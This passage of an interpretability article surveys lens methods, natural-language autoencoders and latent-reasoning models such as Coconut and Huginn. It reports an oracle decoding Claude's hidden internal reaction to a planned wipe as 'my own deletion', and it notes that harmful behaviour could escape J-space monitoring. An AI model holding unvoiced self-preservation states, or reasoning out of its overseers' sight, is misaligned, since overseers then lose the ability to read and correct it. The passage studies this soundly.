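The J-space also leaves out properties that have simple names. In another experiment, the researchers built probes for properties such as verb tense and programming language, then removed the part of each probe that lay along word directions. When Claude read a real past-tense sentence, the tense probe's output rose by about six standard deviations, while "past" stayed low in the J-lens readout.

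When the researchers instead asked Claude to imagine that some JavaScript was written in Python, "python" became much more prominent in the readout, but the probe for real Python code hardly moved. They tested four properties with 24 examples each, and the instruction to imagine a property moved the probe by no more than about one standard deviation in any of them. Claude can therefore represent either a property or its name without the other.

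### Board positions that have no word

Game-playing models are a cleaner case because their vocabularies are small. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs and flip their opponent's discs. Each token named a square, and the model's only task was to predict the next legal move, without being shown the board.

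The researchers could read the colour of the disc on each square from the model's activations. When they changed a disc in those activations, the model switched to predicting moves that were legal on the changed board. The model had therefore computed an intermediate result that its vocabulary couldn't express, since it had tokens for playing on a square but none for "this square is white".

At first, only a non-linear probe could read the board reliably. Nanda and two co-authors later showed that simple directions are enough if they record whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, instead of whether it is black or white. Adam Karvonen found that a model trained on the text of chess games also represents the board, and that editing this representation changes the model's moves.

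These models show that training on tokens can produce useful representations that don't correspond to tokens. They are weaker evidence about Claude because it has words for colours, squares and pieces, and may represent a board with the same directions it uses to produce those words.

### Concepts that take more than one token

The substitute vector that let Gurnee and colleagues swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven is an example of their template lens, which extends the J-lens to words without a single token. They built such vectors for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged the activations at the ends of passages that lead up to it and computed

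$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

Here $\mu_w$ is the average activation for the word, $\mu$ is the average over all words, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations. The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the inverse stable. The resulting direction best separates contexts in which the model is about to output the word from other contexts. By Stein's identity, it would roughly match a J-lens vector if the activations were Gaussian.

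On a question whose unspoken intermediate was "photosynthesis", the template lens ranked that word first, while the J-lens got no closer than "phot". Across 126 questions whose intermediates were one to four tokens long, the J-lens found fewer of the longer ones, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. Swaps showed the same pattern. At least some content outside the ordinary J-space is therefore verbal and takes part in reasoning.

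The template lens has its own faults. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips ahead to the answer, and a few irrelevant words appear repeatedly in its readouts. It also needs a list of words in advance, which isn't practical for long phrases.

The researchers trained a second model, called an oracle, to propose ten phrases at a time. They rewarded it for phrases whose template directions, added together, came close to the original activation. On a piece of faulty code, the oracle produced "delete keys while iterating", which describes the bug. When Claude read the time of an email announcing that Claude would soon be wiped, the oracle produced "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". When Claude continued from the same position, it wrote only the ordinary next text, "2 hours ago".

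The oracle's phrases explained on average 31% of the variance in Claude Haiku 4.5's activations, after rescaling to give all directions equal weight. This figure isn't directly comparable with the J-space's share of less than 10%, which comes from a different model and measure. Like the lenses, the oracle would describe even a wordless state in words. The bug description is more persuasive than the percentage because it is specific and correct.

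Nanda's team found a similar case in Qwen, whose readouts of ambiguous text contained the Chinese tokens for "what does it mean" and "this sentence". These tokens became much less prominent when the team added a sentence explaining the context. When the team subtracted the tokens' directions from the activations, the model became worse at identifying what kind of text it was reading.

Subtracting a direction can damage a model in other ways, so these results aren't conclusive. If they hold up, Qwen represents something like a decision to interpret the text, as well as facts about the text.

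### Describing activations in sentences

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in free text. It consists of two language models. The first writes the description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

Because the two models learn together, they can come to use words in ways that don't match their ordinary meaning. The first might mention dragons whenever an activation has some unrelated property, and the second could learn to recover that property from the word "dragons". The reconstruction would then be accurate, but the description would mislead a human reader.

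Gurnee and colleagues compared the two methods by having an automated investigator judge 18 claims about Claude's internal states in six transcripts, using either NLA descriptions or J-lens readouts. The investigator scored similarly with both tools on four transcripts, but did much better with the NLA on the other two. In one of these, Claude answered an English message in Russian. According to the NLA descriptions, Claude had represented the user as Russian from the start of the message, but the J-lens showed no Russian-related words until the user mentioned vodka.

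The J-lens may have missed content here. However, the correct answers came from earlier work with NLAs, so an error in the NLA's account would have counted against the J-lens.

*Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't*, an informal test posted on LessWrong, injected concepts into Llama 3.3 70B, so the right answer was known. The tester built vectors for concepts such as "elephants" and "secrecy" and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The model named the concept in 80% of trials when the tester injected the inside part, and in none when the tester injected the outside part. The NLA identified both parts every time.

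The outside part made the concept's word far more likely in neutral text, but the model still didn't name the concept when asked about an injected thought. A further test combined the outside part of one concept with the inside part of another. The model named a concept in only three of twelve trials, and each time it was the concept that supplied the inside part.

The main result depends on a boundary that the tester chose after seeing the data. The tester first defined the inside part as whatever fell along the 200 leading directions of the Jacobian. With 16 concepts, this definition gave the opposite result. The model's reports followed the outside part about half the time and never followed the inside part. The tester then changed the scoring of the reports, tried several boundaries, and settled on 2,000 directions, which gave the clearest contrast.

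A block of 2,000 directions is also very different from a combination of about 25 words. The model's stream has 8,192 dimensions, so a random block of that size would capture about 24% of a typical vector. The inside part had about 30%, only slightly more. The contrast between the two parts could still be real, but testing it requires a boundary fixed in advance.

Even if the test holds up, it is better treated as evidence that a verbal concept extends beyond the directions a lens picks out than as a demonstration of non-verbal thought. The tester made the "elephants" vector by asking the model to talk about elephants, and the part outside the boundary still made the model more likely to say the word. The NLA also missed some information, since it never gave the exact character count in a preliminary line-counting test.

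### Wordless reasoning, routine processing or unnamed words

There are three main explanations for activity that the word directions miss. The model might be reasoning in a non-verbal format. It might be doing routine processing that doesn't count as reasoning. Or the content might be verbal but lack a label that the lens can use.

Each explanation fits some of the evidence. Multi-token concepts and the injected "elephants" are most likely verbal content that the J-lens fails to name. Features for page ranges and signals that keep attention on the first token look like routine processing. Line-breaking is the strongest candidate for non-verbal reasoning, because later steps use its intermediate results and researchers have found a non-verbal code for them. The additions inside longer sums are another candidate.

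Whether line-breaking counts as reasoning depends partly on the definition. The model keeps a count, finds the width of earlier lines, works out how much space is left and compares it with the length of the next word. If someone wrote these steps down, we would probably call them simple reasoning. But the model learned this one task from an enormous amount of text, and the code may be useful for little else.

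Gurnee and colleagues suggest independence from the J-space as a working definition of automatic processing. This is a reasonable way to sort tasks, but it can't settle whether models reason without words. If reasoning is whatever uses the J-space, then all reasoning is word-like by definition, and any counterexample would be classed as automatic. The label also fits some tasks poorly. For example, Claude could still answer difficult multiple-choice questions after its J-space content was removed, and few people would say that answering all of them is automatic.

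The researchers say they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They also warn that a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that it no longer appears there, so they don't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to catch it.

A better definition would depend on whether the model can use an intermediate result in a new way that the prompt specifies. Researchers can test this without assuming anything about the result's format. The line-counting experiment comes close to such a test, since giving the first letter of the count is an unusual way to use it. Number words appeared in the readout, and changing them changed the answer. This suggests that Claude converts the count into words when it needs to use it flexibly, but doesn't show that the conversion is necessary.

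A more decisive experiment would edit the curve itself. Researchers could tell Claude to name a fruit if a line has more than 50 characters and a metal otherwise. They would then move the count along the curve from 40 to 60 while holding the number words at their original values. In a second version, they would also hold the directions for relevant phrases, such as "a long line". The three explanations predict different results:

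| Explanation | Number words held fixed | Phrases held fixed as well |
|---|---|---|
| Non-verbal reasoning | The line break and the answer both follow the new count | Both still follow it |
| Routine processing | Only the line break follows it | Only the line break follows it |
| Verbal content without a single-token name | Both follow it | Neither follows it |

Like the earlier clamping experiment, this one would need a control that holds the same number of unrelated directions fixed. The researchers would also have to limit the number of phrases, because using too many would hold the whole stream fixed, and then no edit could change the answer.

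## Models trained to reason without writing tokens

Claude seems to track line length in a non-verbal code, but many of its intermediate steps when it answers factual questions or does longer sums lie along word directions. A word-like format may suit multi-step reasoning, or it may only reflect ordinary training, which rewards a model for the tokens it produces. Some researchers have trained models to reason in vectors, so we can check how much of the word-like format remains when a model doesn't have to write its steps down.

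### Silent steps and longer chains

When Claude works out "spider" and then 8 in one forward pass, the second step has to happen in a later layer than the first. Attention lets later positions read an intermediate result, but only in layers above the one that produced it. An ordinary model can use that result in its early layers only by writing a token and reading it back in. A written chain of thought therefore lets a model perform more steps in sequence, and also gives it a place to store intermediate results.

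A token can carry much less information than the vector a model uses to choose it. Choosing one of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, conveys less than 16 bits, while the vector has hundreds of numbers. Models built for latent reasoning pass on the vector instead of a token. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) distinguishes two ways to do this. Feeding a vector back as the next input adds a position to the sequence, while running the same layers again adds depth without lengthening the sequence.

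An earlier approach gave models extra tokens with no meaningful content. In 2024, Jacob Pfau and two co-authors tested filler tokens such as "..." between a question and its answer, and found that they work well on problems that a model can split into many parallel parts. A filler token carries nothing from the last layer back to the first, so it allows more parallel computation but not a longer sequence of dependent steps.

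### Coconut

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced a method called Coconut that does lengthen it. If $h_t$ is the final vector at position $t$ and $e$ looks up a token's embedding, the next input is

$$\text{ordinary model: } \; e(\text{token chosen from } W_U h_t) \qquad\qquad \text{Coconut: } \; h_t$$

The researchers call each vector that the model feeds back a continuous thought. Six continuous thoughts require seven forward passes, so a 12-layer model can run up to 84 layers in sequence before it starts to answer.

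GPT-2 was trained in stages. It first learned to write out every step of a solution. At stage $k$, continuous thoughts replaced the first $k$ written steps, with one thought per step in logic problems and two in maths problems. The model was trained only to predict the remaining text, so the thoughts had to help with that prediction but did not have to match the steps they replaced.

They compared Coconut with several alternatives on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles they designed to require planning:

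| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Direct answers, trained without any reasoning steps | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the staged training | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Staged training with no thoughts | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Staged training with pause tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |

On ProsQA, Coconut beats written reasoning by almost 20 points, but so does a model that went through the same training stages without continuous thoughts, so the staged training explains nearly all of the gain. On the maths problems, continuous thoughts score about 10 points higher than pause tokens, which are learned filler, but lower than written reasoning. Without the stages, Coconut does no better than answering directly, so GPT-2 didn't learn to use continuous thoughts from questions and answers alone.

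### Whether one vector holds several candidate steps

A ProsQA puzzle consists of statements such as "Every yumpus is a rempus" and a question, such as whether Alex belongs to a certain category. Hao and colleagues argue that Coconut solves these puzzles by something like breadth-first search, which follows every path one step at a time instead of following one to its end.

In principle, a single vector could follow several lines of reasoning at once. Suppose a thought is the sum of the vectors for "lempus" and "grimpus", two categories that Alex belongs to. Attention could then find every statement that begins with either word and add together the vectors for the categories those statements end with. The next thought would contain all the categories two steps from Alex, whereas a model writing out its reasoning would have to start with either "lempus" or "grimpus".

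To look for signs that Coconut searches several paths, the researchers stopped it after one or two thoughts and made it continue in words. In one puzzle, it gave "lempus" the highest probability after the first thought, at 0.33. After the second, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which is reached through "grimpus", so it had not committed to "lempus". But a model that was undecided, and not searching any of the paths, would also spread its probability over several words.

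Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, looked for the same pattern in models that don't feed vectors back. A model that used pause tokens instead, with the same staged training, showed the pattern as clearly as Coconut did. When they kept Coconut's feedback loop but trained on the stages in a partly mixed order, the probability on the right categories fell from one thought to the next instead of rising. The pattern therefore seems to come from the training schedule.

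### Taking the thoughts away

Aswal and colleagues also removed the thoughts when testing the trained models. Their tests included CODI, a method that trains a model to match the internal state of a second model that reasons in writing.

| Model | Logic puzzles, with and without thoughts | Arithmetic, with and without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0%, 97.8% | 35.7%, 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0%, 91.8% | 30.8%, 39.1% |
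| CODI | 80.0%, 80.0% | 41.8%, 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4%, 95.6% | 26.4%, 21.4% |

Coconut's latent thoughts are unnecessary on the logic puzzles. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) also found this in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* by ending the latent phase early. On ProsQA, Coconut and CODI rarely needed any latent thoughts to give the same answers as usual, while models that reasoned in writing needed about half or more of their steps on the tasks tested.

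The arithmetic results seem to favor continuous thoughts much more, but the drop from 35.7% to 7.7% without them probably overstates their contribution. By the end of training, Coconut always had thoughts to work with, so a prompt without them was unfamiliar. A model that Hao and colleagues trained without thoughts scored 21.6% on the same kind of problem. The version trained on mixed stages improved without its thoughts. Its training still included some examples from the first stage, so it may have gone back to writing out its steps.

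A fairer comparison uses one model that can answer in more than one way. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each model on the same data to answer directly, with written steps or with continuous thoughts. On the maths problems, Coconut's accuracy when answering directly was within a point of its accuracy with continuous thoughts. Of the four models tested, only the CODI version of GPT-2 was clearly more accurate with continuous thoughts, by 5.9 points. Training one model in three modes may have made it worse at using continuous thoughts, but these results make it doubtful that such thoughts added much reasoning ability in models this small.

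Thoughts that a model doesn't need can still affect it. On arithmetic, Aswal and colleagues gave Coconut one problem and replaced all its thoughts with those from another. This moved its output most of the way toward the other problem's answer, further than replacing any other part of the input did. But the last thought may already contain the answer, so the swap may have transferred a finished result along with any steps that led to it. On the logic puzzles, replacing the thoughts had no such effect, but greatly amplifying certain directions within them changed some answers, even though the model normally solves the puzzles without those directions.

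### Turning continuous thoughts back into words

A continuous thought is a final-layer vector, so the unembedding can score it against the vocabulary as it does when the model predicts a token. Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded Coconut's thoughts this way on a problem about how long Carmen spends on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudoku puzzles at 5 minutes each. In the first thought, 3 and 10 are among the top tokens, and 30 ranks first in the next. 5 and 8 appear two thoughts later, followed by 40. The last thought has 70, the correct answer.

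To see how common this is, they searched the top ten tokens of each thought for all the numbers in a known solution, requiring each calculation's inputs to appear before its result. For the Coconut version of GPT-2, they found a complete solution in 65% of correctly answered problems, or 93% when they let numbers from the question count as inputs. The other three models reached 65 to 71% with the question's numbers but only 8 to 17% without them, because their thoughts mostly contained results. Solutions taken from unrelated problems appeared at most 8% of the time, so the search wasn't finding numbers that would have appeared anyway.

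The thoughts rarely contained signs such as "+" or "×". The list shows that 3 and 10 became 30, but not the instruction to multiply them. Either the model represents the operation in a form that the unembedding doesn't show, or the weights determine it without storing it in the thought.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe then tried to recover solutions without knowing them in advance. They guessed which calculation a thought represented, changed one of its inputs in the prompt, and checked whether the decoded result changed to match. With the strictest check, they confirmed a full chain of steps in 67% of the problems that Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly. The rates were much lower for wrong answers. This shows that the decoded numbers follow the calculation but, as they point out, not that the model uses them.

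*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) makes the stronger claim that continuous thoughts carry meaningful steps. It reports that, in models of up to 8 billion parameters, shifting these thoughts along directions found by probes improved reasoning without further training. Such a shift could also improve accuracy by making an answer more or less likely overall, so the conclusion needs matched controls like those Aswal and colleagues used.

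Longer chains may be harder for these models to represent. Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) found intermediate states in tasks with fewer than three steps.

### Running the same layers again

In February 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues presented Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that adds depth by repeating layers instead of adding positions. Two opening layers process the text, a core of four layers runs as many times as the user chooses, and two closing layers produce the next token. In each round, the core receives both the output of the opening layers and its own result from the previous round. Sixteen rounds give the model an effective depth of 68 layers.

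Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for intermediate results in Huginn on problems such as (9 + 8) × 2. Their findings depended heavily on which layer they examined and how they decoded its output. After the fourth layer of the core, the logit lens gave words like "friendships" and "impulse", but the same vector gave digits when they passed it through the closing layers first. After the first layer, the logit lens gave digits, and the closing layers gave words such as "answer".

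They then took the layers where each method worked best and followed 67 problems that Huginn solved correctly. The intermediate result and the answer rose in rank together in the early rounds, with the answer ranked higher. If the model had first worked out the intermediate result and then used it, the intermediate result should have risen first. In most examples the two switched places at around the sixth round, which might be a sign of some rechecking. More rounds didn't help much. On GSM8K without written steps, accuracy went from 3.1% with four rounds to 4.9% with 32, compared with at least 24.9% when Huginn wrote out its reasoning.

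Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, fitted J-lenses to Huginn and to Ouro, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its stack of 48 layers four times. A J-lens aimed at the final output, as in the original method, showed only punctuation in Ouro's first three loops. Words appeared when they aimed a separate lens at the end of each loop. On a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the first loop showed "boots" and "shoe", and the second showed "Italy". The punctuation was a fault of the lens aimed at the final output, though a reader could easily have mistaken it for wordless reasoning.

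When Huginn was asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, their lenses showed "Tokyo" by the second or third round, and it stayed readable through all sixteen. Tokyo is the answer and Japan is the intermediate step, so this doesn't contradict Lu and colleagues. On the boot riddle, Italy hardly appeared in Huginn's readouts, and the model wrongly answered that the country's currency before 2002 was the euro. Swapping the intermediate step worked on only 5 of 90 two-step questions. Some intermediate steps appeared, such as "French" in a question about the currency used where the Eiffel Tower stands, but neither study found much multi-step reasoning in Huginn.

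When a word stays readable for sixteen rounds, Huginn is repeatedly working out the answer from the question rather than building on a stored thought. Wang and Reid tested this by replacing, partway through, the input that the core receives from the opening layers with the input from a different prompt. Huginn switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 trials, even when the replacement came after twelve rounds. The old answer faded within about two rounds, so Huginn has only a short memory of its earlier rounds.

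### The effect of training on the format

Ouro is easiest to read at the end of each loop, where its developers trained it to predict the next token. The logit lens gives the actual next token a probability of more than 0.6 at those points. Huginn was trained only on its final output, and the probability stays below 0.05 until the closing layers, though this is still far above chance. Wang and Reid suggest that Huginn remains faintly readable throughout because the number of rounds varied during training, so the closing layers had to work with states from many depths.

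The two models also differ in what they can report. When an intervention redirected content that Huginn had computed itself, Huginn almost always put that content into words, but it named none of 97 concepts that the researchers injected. Ouro did name injected concepts. The models differ in size, design and training, so we can't confidently attribute this difference to the extra supervision.

Coconut and CODI were even more likely to produce readable thoughts. Both started from models that already used their final vectors to choose tokens. Coconut was then trained on solutions written in numbers and words, and CODI was trained to imitate a model that wrote them. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to score possible output tokens, so a final vector that favours "30" is already similar to the input the model would have received if it had written "30". Dilgren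 and Wiegreffe acknowledge that this kind of training may explain their results.

Finding words in continuous thoughts is therefore weak evidence that reasoning requires words. Success with continuous thoughts shows that a network can carry an intermediate result forward without choosing a token. But it is little evidence that ordinary models reason in a wordless format, because an ordinary model never receives its own final vector as input, and GPT-2 learned to use one only after staged training.

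*J-CoT* tests whether word directions are a good way to carry reasoning forward. After each cycle of computation, its method describes the activations at eight extra positions as amounts of J-lens vectors and passes only these amounts to the next cycle. On eight benchmarks with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the version with no extra training averaged 47.9%, compared with 45.8% for written reasoning and 47.5% for the best competing method that passes on whole vectors. A version with some training reached 50.2%.

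A description of a vector in word coordinates can preserve enough to be useful. J-CoT's strongest result is on ProsQA, where it reached 88.8%, compared with 84.0% for whole vectors and 79.0% for text. But GPT-2 could solve those puzzles without any latent steps, so ProsQA may not be a good test of what the steps can carry. It also isn't clear that the words themselves matter, because the experiments didn't include a comparison between J-lens vectors and an equally large set of random directions.

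Neel Nanda expects that long training on latent reasoning could move a model's representations away from words. This fits his view that concepts line up with output directions partly because models often go on to output them as words. If a model mostly passes vectors to itself, its layers still need to use the same directions as each other, but there is less pressure for those to be the directions that the unembedding reads. None of the models here has had enough of this training to test his prediction.

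Researchers could test whether a model's latent reasoning changes format by training the model for much longer, rewarding only the final answer, and decoding and editing its thoughts at regular intervals. If the thoughts became harder to decode but edits still changed the answers in specific ways, the model would have moved its reasoning into another format. If the edits also lost their effect, the model would probably have stopped using the thoughts.

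The type of output might matter as much as the amount of training. Coconut, CODI, Huginn and Ouro all still have to answer in text. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that image-producing models could develop visual content, but the J-lens would show it only in some designs. If a model built its pictures from a vocabulary of image tokens, the J-lens would have a vector for each token and could show a visual step as a fragment of a picture. If the model instead passed its vectors to a separate image generator, the unembedding would have no rows for visual content, and the lens would miss it.

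A useful test would be to ask the first kind of model a yes-or-no question about whether two shapes match after one is rotated. If swapping image-token directions in the middle layers changed the answer, but swapping the words for the same shapes and angles did not, the model would be using a visual format to reach a verbal answer.
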